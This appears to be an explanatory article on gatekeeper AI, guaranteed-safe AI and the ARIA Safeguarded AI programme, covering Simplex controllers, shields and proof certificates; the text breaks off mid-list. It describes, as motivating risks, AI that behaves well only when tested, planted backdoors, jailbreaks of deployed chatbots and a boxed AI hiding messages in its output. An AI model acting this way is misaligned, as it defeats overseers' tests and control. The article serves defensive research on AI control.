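# Gatekeeper AI in guaranteed-safe AI proposals and the ARIA Safeguarded AI programme

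## What is a gatekeeper AI, and what problem is it meant to solve?

In AI safety research, a gatekeeper is a system that lets another AI system act only if a safety check succeeds. The check tests the AI's proposed action (or, in some versions, the whole AI before deployment) against a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a written statement of which outcomes are acceptable. If the check fails, a simpler, better-understood system takes over. The idea belongs to a family of proposals called guaranteed safe AI (GS AI). From 2024 it was the organising idea of Safeguarded AI, a research programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

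Balancing an electricity grid is one use ARIA had in mind. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) put the cost of balancing Britain's grid at £7 billion over 2022/3, so even a small improvement would save a lot of money. The details that follow, including the numbers, are illustrative and not an ARIA design.

Suppose an AI dispatcher decides every five minutes which power stations run and which batteries charge or discharge. It does this very well, but nobody fully understands how. At noon it proposes to shut down a gas plant that is idling in reserve and rely on offshore wind and one large battery instead. The proposal first goes to the gatekeeper, which also receives the current readings (line loads, frequency, battery charge). The gatekeeper has a model of how power flows shift when a line or generator drops out, and the model uses a range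 for wind and demand over the next half hour rather than a single forecast. Its specification requires, roughly, that the probability of any line exceeding its limit or any district losing power during that half hour stay below one in a million.

At noon the battery can cover the shortfall even at the low end of the wind range, so the bound holds and the gatekeeper allows the command. Two hours later the battery is nearly empty, and the dispatcher proposes the same command for another plant. A lull in the wind combined with the loss of one line would now overload a second line. The calculated probability of this is one in ten thousand, so the gatekeeper rejects the command. A conventional dispatch program, which keeps more gas plants running and costs more, sets dispatch for the next five minutes.

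The check is the same whether an unsafe plan is an honest mistake or an attempt at sabotage. A wasteful plan can also pass, as long as it is safe. A refusal means that the check did not succeed against a deliberately cautious model. Some refused plans would have been fine, and the operator uses more gas as a result of refusing them.

### Why not just test the AI?

The obvious alternative is to test the AI thoroughly before deploying it. David Dalrymple (2024) argues in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis behind the ARIA programme he directed, that testing can reveal problems but a clean result gives very little confidence. Developers mostly test in two ways. In an evaluation, they put a finite set of questions to the model, sample its answers and estimate how often the answers are unsafe. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst output they can, and the model passes if they find nothing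 unsafe. Dalrymple objects that users will write prompts that were not in the test set. They will also build software that calls the model repeatedly and feeds its output back in ("scaffolding"), and the number of possible scaffolds grows even faster than the number of possible prompts.

The difference between what testing delivers and what Dalrymple wants is easiest to see written out. An evaluation estimates an average over a finite set $Q$ of questions and compares it with a threshold $p$:

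$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} P(\text{unsafe} \mid q) \le p$$

Dalrymple wants a bound that holds separately for every condition $C$ in an infinite family $I$ of plausible starting conditions:

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid C) \le p \quad \text{for every } C \in I$$

A model can satisfy the first inequality and still fail every time in some condition that is rare in $Q$ or missing from it. The second inequality rules that out for every condition in $I$. But sampling alone can't establish the second inequality, because $I$ is infinite. Establishing it requires reasoning about whole regions of conditions at once, which requires a mathematical description of them.

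Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues make a longer version of the case in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper whose seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They point out that ChatGPT was evaluated in detail for several months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also give a harder case, in which a saboteur plants a backdoor in a model, and the backdoor is cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who doesn't know the trigger. Their third example is a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. They write that one may conclude its failure rate is probably below one per million miles in the same operating conditions. The evidence for this is weak, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have about a 37% chance of covering a million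 miles without failing. The conditions may also change. Once human drivers are used to such cars, they might start to drive more aggressively around them.

The most serious worry for advanced systems is that a system might detect features that occur only in tests, behave well when it finds them, and behave differently in deployment. More testing of the same kind would not address this, because any conclusion drawn from tests assumes that inputs in deployment will resemble the test inputs, and such a system exploits that assumption.

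Testing is still useful, and Dalrymple and colleagues describe ways to get stronger bounds from experiments, such as adversarial testing, randomised simulations, and fault trees that combine the failure rates of separate components. For example, if two redundant detectors each fail at most once in $n$ cases, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in $n^2$. They want a portfolio of methods that includes both tests that take little effort and proofs that take much more. But they claim that tests will not suffice for dangerous enough systems. As evidence, they note that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade once engineers had a deeper theory. Materials and inspection also improved over that time, so better theory is probably not the whole explanation.

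An obvious objection is that a guarantee based on a model of the world assumes the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a model at least puts those beliefs in writing, where a regulator or critic can challenge them. That is a fair reply, but the guarantee still depends heavily on the model being right.

### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

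Dalrymple and colleagues call a system guaranteed safe when it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which a world model, a safety specification and a verifier produce between them. Their Definition 3.1 sets conditions on each:

- The specification has to encode how much risk society accepts, ideally settled by collective deliberation.
- The verifier has to give a quantitative assurance that the system meets the specification according to the world model.
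- The world model has to cover every future effect of the system and its surroundings that bears on the specification, and where feasible it should overstate the range of what could happen.

The condition on the world model is very demanding. If the grid specification mentions hospitals losing power, the model must include every way a dispatch command could cause that, including through slow damage to a transformer.

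A *world model* is a mathematical description of how actions change the relevant part of the world. Without one, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, for example that no command exceeds 500 megawatts. Harm usually comes from what the command then does to the grid. The model needs only enough detail to express the specification, and it is separate from any internal model of the world the AI may have. It must also represent two kinds of uncertainty. Some things, like tomorrow's wind, can be given probabilities. When there is no sensible probability to assign, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, the model lists the possibilities and the guarantee must hold for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, since it may not be possible to build an accurate and readable model of a person.

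The *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable, often by setting a maximum probability of harm. It differs from the reward that developers commonly train an AI to maximise. A reward for cheap electricity, for example, can always go higher, so the AI always has a reason to keep optimising. Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, after which the pressure to optimise stops. Specifications range from narrow ones, such as requiring that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens, to very broad ones, such as requiring that an AI never take an action likely to harm a person. The broad kind needs formal definitions of harm and causation.

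The *verifier* establishes whether the system, or one of its proposed actions, meets the specification relative to the world model. Ideally it produces a formal proof. Otherwise it may give an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes accurate as the computer runs longer. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, automated searches for failures are in the middle, and they consider the guarantees strong only at level 8 and above.

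The whole scheme relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof that took enormous effort to discover. An untrusted AI can therefore search for a proof and provide a *proof certificate*, which is evidence that the small trusted program checks. People don't need to understand the proof or the AI that found it. The main AI can also remain a black box, because the guarantee concerns what it does according to the world model, not how it works inside.

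The system must also stay safe after the gatekeeper refuses an action. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that cutting off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving would not be safe, so a guaranteed safe system should have a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. In their driving example, the backup follows a smaller core set of safety rules and makes weaker assumptions about the road.

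### The Simplex architecture

By the 1990s, control engineers had an arrangement of this kind called Simplex. It has a capable main controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple backup controller that engineers trust, and a decision module that switches between them. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, summarized the principle in the title of a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under Sha, described Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

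*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with a slow sorting program that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot verify. The fast program can rearrange the items in a list but cannot add, delete or alter any. When it finishes, a quick pass down the list checks the order. If the order is wrong, or the fast program overruns its time limit, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

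Physical control is harder, because often no one can tell whether a command is correct. Sha's switch therefore checks the state the command would lead to. It rejects the command if that state might be unstable, and otherwise accepts it without confirming that it is correct. His real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the 747, by then in use for over 25 years. Under the main controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary one can keep it stable. A Simplex-type gatekeeper similarly needs assurance at every step that the backup can still recover from the state the next action leads to.

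### From factory upgrades to ARIA

Simplex began as a way to upgrade industrial software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that never installed a proven process improvement because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. Running several copies of a program and taking a majority vote doesn't solve this problem, because the old copies outvote the new ones until a majority have been upgraded, and then a bug in the new version brings down the system. Simplex instead lets the controllers differ, provided that they all meet the same safety constraints, which it keeps separate from the performance targets. Gatekeeper designs inherit that separation, so the backup controller has to be safe but its performance can be mediocre.

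In AI safety, the idea grew out of a different worry, about what a very capable AI might do if people gave it a goal and let it act. In a December 2022 post, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, proposed splitting the work into three parts: learning a world model and eliciting what people want, planning against that model, and acting in real time. Unlike Simplex, the proposal included a large, human-readable world model with ranges of probability built in. It also included a formal checker that clever AI could speed up but not corrupt, since the AI's suggestions would affect only how much computation the check took, not whether its result was correct. The plan went far beyond power grids and was meant to get humanity through the period of greatest risk from AI. Dalrymple called it an early draft, and in 2024 he noted that the ARIA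 thesis had largely superseded it.

The phrase "open agency" comes from Eric Drexler, of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. Dalrymple credits him with the underlying model, though the write-up he cites dates from 2023, after the post. Drexler argued against handing a consequential task to a single opaque agent that sets its own plans and carries them out. In his scheme, some models propose plans, others criticise them, and others carry out bounded pieces of the chosen plan on a budget and a schedule. A very capable model could fill any of these roles. The critic models select plans by comparison and judgement, not proof, so Drexler contributed the division of labour but not the guarantee.

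Also in 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed extending formal proof to hardware. According to a summary by Dalrymple and colleagues, they wanted sensors, memory and processors that provably meet their specifications, and larger systems built from those parts, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips. Both men co-authored the 2024 position paper that named and defined this family of approaches and set out scales for comparing them. The paper does not present the three-part architecture as new, and traces it as far back as a 1961 problem-solving program. Dalrymple and three co-authors say they discovered how similar their agendas were at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley.

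ARIA provided £59 million over four years and set a narrower target. Dalrymple's thesis promised a proof of concept in at least one limited domain, where a system with a gatekeeper would beat existing operations on both performance and robustness. The thesis also explicitly reintroduced the backup policy. If verification of the high-performance policy fails, the system should switch to the backup, which performs less well but has stronger guarantees across a wider variety of situations. The thesis cites a later variant of Simplex as one method for doing this.

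The thesis also listed the doubts it had to overcome. Sceptics held that no one can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world, that an AI which provably met such a specification would not be economically competitive, and that even if it were, the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead. People still dispute whether harm can be specified well enough and whether a gatekept AI can compete with an unrestricted one. They also dispute whether a usable fallback exists outside narrow control problems, which the thesis did not list among the doubts. A grid operator can return to a conventional dispatch program, but it is much less clear what the fallback would be for an AI that writes software or runs a company's research.

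## How can a verified backup make an untrusted controller safe?

A backup controller helps only if it takes over in time. Full braking won't keep a fast car from hitting a wall two metres away. The decision module therefore has to switch to the backup while the backup can still bring the system to safety, which may be well before anything looks wrong. A *recoverable state* is a state from which the backup can reach safety and stay there, according to the world model. If every command leaves the system in a recoverable state, the system stays safe even when the main controller is faulty or hostile. ARIA borrows this idea for its gatekeeper design.

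### Checking the backup in advance or at every step

In classical Simplex, before the system runs, engineers identify a region of recoverable states and prove that the backup keeps the system safe from every state in it. Within that region, they define a smaller switching region, chosen so that no single command from the main controller can take the system out of the larger region. While the system runs, the decision module only has to look up whether the current state is still in the switching region. This lookup is quick, but the method requires a backup that engineers can verify.

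That requirement rules out some good controllers. Model-predictive control and neural networks often work well in practice, but both are hard to prove safe in advance. A model-predictive controller plans several seconds ahead, carries out the first command, and then plans again from the system's new state. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, show that checks at run time can replace the advance proof. (CPS are cyber-physical systems, or physical machines under software control.) Their architecture treats both controllers as black boxes and verifies each plan the backup produces at the moment it is needed.

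One step of the black-box design goes roughly like this:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller proposes a plan, which is a finite sequence of commands starting from wherever the main controller's command would leave the system.
3. The decision module uses the world model to work out what could happen if the system carried out the command and then the plan. It checks that the system would stay safe throughout and finish somewhere it can remain safe indefinitely.
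4. If the check succeeds, the system carries out the command, and the decision module stores the new plan in place of the old one.
5. If the check fails or runs out of time, the system carries out the next command from the plan that the module already has in store.

In step 5 the module discards both the new plan and the main controller's command. A bad plan from the backup controller therefore does no harm, because the system falls back on an older plan that passed its check.

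### The induction proof

A short proof by induction shows that this keeps the system safe. $F(x,u)$ is the set of states that are possible, according to the world model, one step after command $u$ in state $x$. Some safe states are also resting states, where a simple command, such as keeping the brakes on, holds the system indefinitely. A plan is *good* from $x$ if every sequence of states it could produce under the model stays safe and ends in a resting state. The claim to prove is that at the start of every step, the system is in a safe state and the decision module has a plan that is good from that state.

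In the base case, engineers start the system in a safe state and give the decision module a good plan. For a parked car, the plan is to stay parked.

For the induction step, suppose that in state $x_t$ the claim is true, the stored plan is $(b_1, b_2, \dots, b_n)$, and the main controller proposes $u$.

- If the module accepts $u$, its check has shown that $u$ is safe and that the new plan is good from every state in $F(x_t,u)$. The next state is one of these, so the claim is true there too.
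- If the module refuses $u$, the system carries out $b_1$. The stored plan was good from $x_t$, so the next state is safe and the remaining commands $(b_2, \dots, b_n)$ form a good plan from it. If no commands remain, the system is at rest and the holding command keeps it there.

So if the claim is true at one step, it is true at the next, and therefore at every step.

The proof doesn't depend on how either controller works. The main controller could be a large neural network, a random number generator or a saboteur. The backup controller could also fail often, and the system would then spend more time carrying out old plans.

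The proof makes several other assumptions. The real next state must be in $F(x_t,u)$, and the sensors must report the current state correctly, or at least give a range that contains it. The decision module must be free of bugs and deliver the stored command on time, even if a check hangs. The resting states must also be safe in reality. Standing still is usually safe for a car, but not in the fast lane of a motorway. For many tasks people want AI to do, it is hard to name any resting state.

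The proof also doesn't show that the system will get anything done. If the main controller proposes only dangerous commands and the backup's plan is to stop, the car stops and stays where it is.

The architecture's designers tested it on two problems. In one, model-predictive control kept a group of coordinating robots safe. In the other, neural networks prevented collisions among groups of simulated F-16 aircraft. The networks occasionally produced unsafe actions, but the guarantee against collisions still held. Classical Simplex could not have used such a network as the backup, because a controller that sometimes outputs unsafe actions can't be proved safe by itself.

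The black-box design needs more computation while the system runs than classical Simplex does, because it has to predict a whole plan at every step, for every uncertainty in the model, whereas classical Simplex looks up one state. If the prediction takes too long, the system remains safe, but the main controller's command is not used at that step.

### A car with 50 metres to stop

To illustrate the check, suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 50 m ahead. In the world model, full braking slows the car at 6 m/s². The decision module chooses an action every half second, and the backup plan is always to brake fully until the car stops.

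If the car has speed $v$ and accelerates at $a$ for a time $T$ before braking at rate $B$, the distance it needs is

$$vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2B}.$$

The first two terms are the distance covered before the next decision, and the last is the braking distance from the new speed. The module allows a command only if the total is no more than the gap.

The main controller first proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². The car would cover 10.25 m in the next half second and reach 21 m/s. It would then need another 36.75 m to stop, for a total of 47 m, so the module allows the command and stores the braking plan, which consists of seven half-second commands.

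Now 39.75 m remain. The main controller proposes holding the speed at 21 m/s. The car would then travel 10.5 m before the next decision and need another 36.75 m to brake, for a total of 47.25 m, so the module rejects the proposal and the car begins the stored plan. If it brakes fully throughout, it stops with 3 m to spare.

The main controller may get control back before then. After half a second of full braking, the car is doing 18 m/s with 30 m left. If the main controller now proposes braking a little less hard, at 5 m/s² for half a second, the total stopping distance is 28.4 m, so the module allows it. A refusal applies to only one command, and the main controller can propose another at the next step.

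Suppose, though, that the road is damp and full braking is really only 5 m/s². Every calculation above is still correct, and the decision module does everything the proof requires. But from 21 m/s the car now needs 44.1 m to stop and has 39.75 m. It hits the obstacle at

$$\sqrt{21^2 - 2 \times 5 \times 39.75} \approx 6.6 \text{ m/s},$$

or about 24 km/h. The proof holds only relative to the model. What is worse, the car was not in danger at the start, because even on the damp road it could have stopped from 20 m/s in 40 m. It crashed because the decision module approved an acceleration that used up the real margin.

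A more cautious model would have prevented this. With $B = 5$, accelerating needs 54.35 m, so the module blocks it. Holding 20 m/s needs exactly 50 m, so the module only just allows it. On a dry road, this caution would make the car slower for no benefit. An untrusted main controller makes the choice of model harder because it may repeatedly push the system to the limit of what the check allows, where a small modelling error does the most damage.

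### Shields

The black-box design tests one command against one backup plan, whereas a *shield* identifies all the available actions that are safe and lets a learning agent choose among them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) designed shields for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Some errors could be expensive or dangerous, so the shield has to work from the first trial.

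Designers write the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. A rule might require a valve to stay open for at least three seconds each time it opens. Designers also supply a simplified, finite model of how the environment can behave, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction.

A program then treats the problem as a game. At each turn the environment makes any move that the abstraction allows and the system answers with an action. The system loses if it ever breaks a rule. The program starts with all the states in which no rule is broken and removes any state from which the environment could force the system out of the set. It repeats this until there is nothing left to remove. The remaining set $W$ is called the winning region. When the game is in state $g$ and the shield observes $l$, it permits the actions

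$$\{a : \mathrm{next}(g,l,a) \in W\}.$$

As long as the system is in $W$, this set contains at least one action, because the program has already removed every state where it would be empty. The central thing to prove about any shield is that every state it permits has at least one permitted action. Otherwise, an agent could obey the shield and still reach a state where the shield forbids every action while the car or aircraft keeps moving. In black-box Simplex, the stored plan ensures that a permitted action is always available.

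Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in when the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield refuses to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because opening it at 94 would commit the tank to three seconds of inflow, or up to 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since closing it at 3 would allow the tank to run dry before the valve could open again. The program derived these limits by solving a game with 602 states, and it built the shield in less than a second.

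A shield also provably interferes as little as possible given its abstraction. For any action it blocks, there is an environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, in which taking the action would create a risk that no later choice could remove. A vaguer abstraction fits more environments, so the shield must block more actions.

If the environment does something that the abstraction ruled out, the shield permits every action from then on. This is because the construction counts the game as won by the system, so every later action leads to a winning state. This is mathematically reasonable, since the shield guarantees safety only in environments that match the abstraction. But the designer of a real machine would want the opposite response, perhaps an alarm and a cautious stop, and would have to build it separately.

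A shield can sit before the agent and give it a list of safe actions, or sit after it and replace unsafe choices. The second arrangement also works with an already trained agent that has no information about the shield. The shield then has to stay on after training, because the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions. If the agent receives the ordinary reward whenever the shield corrects it, training doesn't discourage those proposals, and penalizing them doesn't guarantee that they will stop.

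Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four settings:

- In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or another moving robot. In one it also had to avoid staying on a bomb for more than two steps. The shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds to compute. Only unshielded robots received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster.
- A simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, and the shielded car never crashed.
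- In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing early without any rescued divers. The agent scored about as well as it did without a shield and broke neither rule.
- In the water tank, learners with and without shields both found the best policy, but the shielded ones got there much sooner.

Shields didn't slow learning in these tests and often sped it up, probably because the agents wasted less time on disasters. But the tests provide little evidence about what happens when the model is wrong, because the grid-world abstractions were exact, and in *Seaquest* the shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator while the agent saw only the screen.

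### When no action is completely safe

A shield of this kind treats each action as either safe or unsafe. In traffic, every action including braking carries some risk of a collision, so a rule that forbids all risk would forbid everything. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, replaced the yes-or-no test with probabilities. Their model is a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. For each action $\alpha$, a program calculates the lowest probability of an accident that the agent can still achieve after taking it. Call this $\mathrm{risk}(\alpha)$. The shield permits $\alpha$ if

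$$\delta \cdot \mathrm{risk}(\alpha) \le \min_{\alpha'} \mathrm{risk}(\alpha'),$$

where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. At $\delta = 1$ the shield permits only the safest actions, and at $\delta = 0$ it permits everything. If the safest action carries a 1% risk and $\delta$ is 0.5, the shield permits any action with a risk of up to 2%.

The safest action always passes this test, so the agent always has at least one permitted action. But the threshold is relative to the safest action's risk, so when that risk is 40%, the same shield permits actions with a risk of up to 80%. An absolute limit, such as 2% in every state, would rule out such actions, but Jansen and colleagues warn that it may leave the agent with no permitted action.

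Risks can also add up across decisions, because $\mathrm{risk}(\alpha)$ assumes that the agent makes the safest possible choice at every later step, which a reward-seeking agent will not do. If it accepts an extra 1% chance of an accident at each of a hundred decisions, its chance of at least one accident is about 63%, although each decision looked acceptable. The shield could give a real guarantee by assuming the worst about later choices, but it might then block so much that the agent could do nothing useful.

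Jansen and colleagues tested their shields on the arcade game *Pac-Man*, where ghosts chase the player through a maze. They learned how ghosts behave by watching them in small mazes, then used this to calculate the risk of being caught within the next ten steps. They limited the calculation to ten steps because errors in a learned model build up over time, and because over an unlimited future the probability of an accident is often 1 whatever the agent does. They also let the shield become more permissive when the agent stopped making progress. The results over 300 training games were:

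| Maze size | Ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Average score without shield | Average score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

The shield helped in every maze, and in the largest one the player survived long enough to score far better. But a game ends only when the player wins or a ghost catches it, and with three or four ghosts the shielded player was almost always caught. Jansen and colleagues explain that a ten-step shield can't keep the player from being surrounded. A move can be safe for ten steps and still lead into a trap that closes on the twelfth. Black-box Simplex avoids this by requiring its plans to end in a resting state, but *Pac-Man* doesn't have one.

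Another test used a warehouse where forklifts met in narrow corridors. With no shield, the forklift completed 16% of its runs. With a shield at the eight crossings nearest the exit, it completed 71%. Shielding more crossings made little further difference.

The shields took a lot of computation. Leaving out the rewards reduced the model for one *Pac-Man* maze from about $10^{50}$ states to $10^{12}$, and the program then split the problem into many smaller ones, but the largest maze still took nearly six hours on a single processor thread. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) describes a method for models that are too large to check in advance. The method computes the shield for the next decision while the agent is still carrying out its current task.

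### Learning how good the brakes are

The car on the damp road crashed because its model had the wrong braking rate, but a more cautious model would have made it drive slowly everywhere. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that starts with cautious assumptions and relaxes them as measurements come in.

Their basic example is a train that has to stop before a point $e$ on the track. At position $x$ and speed $v$, it may accelerate at rate $A$ until the next decision only if

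$$x + vT + \tfrac{1}{2}AT^2 + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e.$$

This is the car's rule again, with $e - x$ as the gap. Here, though, the designers prove once, before the train runs, that the rule works in every state. They use differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion, and an interactive proof assistant helps with the parts that a computer can't prove alone. The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that stays true as the system runs. For the train, the invariant is that it could still stop in time if it braked now. The designers have to show that:

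- the invariant implies safety;
- every permitted action, followed by whatever the physical world does until the next decision, preserves the invariant;
- at least one permitted action exists whenever the invariant is true;
- better knowledge never turns a state that counted as safe into an unsafe one.

The third condition, that a safe action always exists, is the same one the water-tank shield had to meet. A constructive proof of it can also provide the backup, because the designers have to specify the safe action and a program can extract it from the proof. For the train, the backup is full braking.

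To make the shield adaptive, Feng and colleagues replace $B$ with a lower bound on the real braking rate, which the system improves using noisy measurements. Suppose the car's designers are certain only that full braking achieves at least 4 m/s². From 20 m/s the car would need all 50 m to stop, so the shield would permit only full braking. Now suppose measurements from earlier braking on the same road average 5.5 m/s², each with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.5 m/s². If the designers accept a one-in-a-million chance that the bound is wrong, a single measurement of 5.5 supports a bound of only about 3.1, which is lower than the 4 they were already certain of. A hundred independent measurements support a bound of about 5.26. The shield now lets the car hold its speed, which needs 48 m, but still blocks the acceleration, which needs a little over 52 m.

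Each such estimate has some chance of being wrong, which the system counts against a fixed safety budget. If the budget is one in a million, the chances of error for all the estimates can't add up to more than that. Once the budget is used up, the system keeps its current bounds and stops learning. Feng and colleagues prove that if the system starts in a state that satisfies the invariant and the environment fits the model, it stays safe forever with a probability of at least one minus the budget.

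The untrusted agent may help decide which measurements to combine and when to spend the budget. If it could see the measurements, it might cheat by keeping only those that made the brakes look good. The framework therefore hides the measured values from the part of the agent that makes these choices, and never reuses a measurement in a later decision.

Feng and colleagues compared agents with no shield, with an adaptive shield, and with a fixed shield that could not learn. Returns are the average reward in testing, and crashes are averages over several training runs:

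| Task | Return, no shield | Return, fixed shield | Return, adaptive shield | Crashes in training, no shield | Crashes in testing, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train going up and down one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 110.7 | 1.3 |
| Train on irregular tracks, accurate sensors | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 102.7 | 0.0 |
| Train on smoother tracks, noisy sensors | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94.3 | 0.7 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 325.7 | 0.7 |
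| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987.0 | 25.0 |

Agents with either kind of shield never crashed, in training or in testing. The fixed shield made every agent perform much worse, and learning recovered between about half and all of the lost performance. The adaptive shield increased computing time during training by at most 15%.

The bridge task shows most clearly why learning matters. A robot has to cross a river without knowing where the bridge is, and it can see the bridge only from nearby with its lamp on. A fixed shield could never establish that any crossing point was safe, so the robot never got across. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and move along the bank until it found the bridge.

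The lack of crashes is limited evidence of safety because the simulations matched the assumptions of the proof. A crash would have pointed to an error in the proof or the code, or to very bad luck. The shield also still depends on a model, even though it learns. It learns the values only of unknown quantities that its designers included, under assumptions they chose about the noise and about how quickly conditions can change. In the varied-track task, the designers had to give the shield a limit on how fast the slope could change along the track. Using the car's estimate of 5.26 m/s² similarly assumes that the next stretch of road grips as well as the last one. If there is ice around the bend, a hundred measurements from dry tarmac will narrow the shield's range of estimates around a value that is wrong for ice, which will make the crash worse.

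## What would ARIA's gatekeeper check, and when?

Shields and Simplex controllers work while a system is running. ARIA's publicity suggested that its gatekeeper would too, by inspecting each action of another AI. ARIA announced a gatekeeper that would keep other AI agents within agreed guardrails, and in an August 2024 call for proposals Dalrymple described a system that monitors those agents.

In the workflow in Dalrymple's 2024 thesis, though, the main check comes before the AI acts. A small program checks a proof about everything the controller might do, and the operator deploys the controller only if the proof holds. Checking every action is one of three ways the thesis lists to build a controller that can pass this check. In its updated thesis, ARIA also described the original aim as deploying powerful AI only through gatekeeper frameworks.

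### Writing the model and the specification

The workflow starts with one large pretrained AI model. Developers make several copies and train each for a different job. One copy discusses risks and benefits with the people deciding how much risk to accept, and drafts quantitative specifications from what they tell it. Other copies interview scientists, read papers or analyse raw data, and draft pieces of the world model. Dalrymple's examples include extracting physical parameters from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and pictures of charts.

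These copies can only propose changes to the model or the specification, and people review every change before accepting it. Every later step in the workflow assumes that the model correctly describes what could happen, so a proof that a battery never overheats can't be relied on if reviewers approved the wrong heat capacity. The thesis therefore calls for a modelling language that people can read and proof software can process. It also limits the modelling assistants to roughly human-level ability, presumably because reviewers could miss a mistake or a deliberate distortion by a much more capable assistant.

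Dalrymple wanted this language to be a general framework in which separate teams could write models and connect them. Epidemiologists' model of a lockdown could then feed into a model of the power grid, since a lockdown changes when people use electricity. He did not want programmers to build a list of the things in the world into the language, because no such list would ever be complete.

Software needs much less of this because, as Dalrymple notes, the world model for verified software is implicit in the logic of the specification. For example, whether a sorting program returns the right list does not depend on the weather. ARIA left software out of that call and concentrated on systems that act on the physical world, because AI researchers already thought verified software was possible and valuable.

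### Training a controller that can be proved safe

Two more copies of the AI model do the work that people can't follow in detail. One becomes the controller, and the other searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification. The thesis allows both to be far more capable than humans.

Training and proof search form a loop. If the search finds a situation in which the controller breaks the specification, that situation goes into the next round of training. If a proof is invalid, the checking software returns an error message. Developers may also shrink or simplify the network to make it easier to analyse. The loop therefore selects for controllers that are both good at the task and easy to prove safe, and it may pass over a better controller whose safety can't be proved.

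In an April 2025 call for proposals, Dalrymple described the AI that produces the controller and the proof as a highly advanced system that would be unsafe to deploy directly. Developers would therefore keep it in a secure box and take out only its solutions and their certificates. The certificates were also supposed to show that each solution was unique. The call doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that an AI able to choose among many safe controllers could use the choice to pass a hidden message or favour an aim of its own.

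The checker then tests the certificate. Engineers have formally verified the checker, so a clever but invalid proof should not get through. The controller in the proof is a mathematical function, which must still be turned into a program that runs on a real computer. The thesis lists a tool for doing this with high assurance as a stretch goal. ARIA later cancelled the strand of the programme that was to develop the machine-learning parts of this workflow.

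### A certificate small enough to check by hand

Suppose a controller keeps a grid's frequency close to 50 Hz. Every second it cancels half of the current deviation, and then disturbances push the frequency up or down by at most 0.1 Hz. If $d$ is the deviation now, the deviation a second later is

$$d' = \tfrac{1}{2}d + w, \qquad |w| \le 0.1.$$

The specification requires the grid's frequency to always stay within 0.5 Hz of its target, and it starts within 0.2 Hz. These numbers are invented, but a real certificate would use the same kind of reasoning.

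Simulations could never cover every starting point and sequence of disturbances, but a certificate for this controller can be a single number, 0.2. The claim is that a deviation within 0.2 Hz always stays within 0.2 Hz, and the checker has to confirm three things:

- The grid starts within 0.2 Hz.
- Every deviation within 0.2 Hz is allowed, since 0.2 is less than 0.5.
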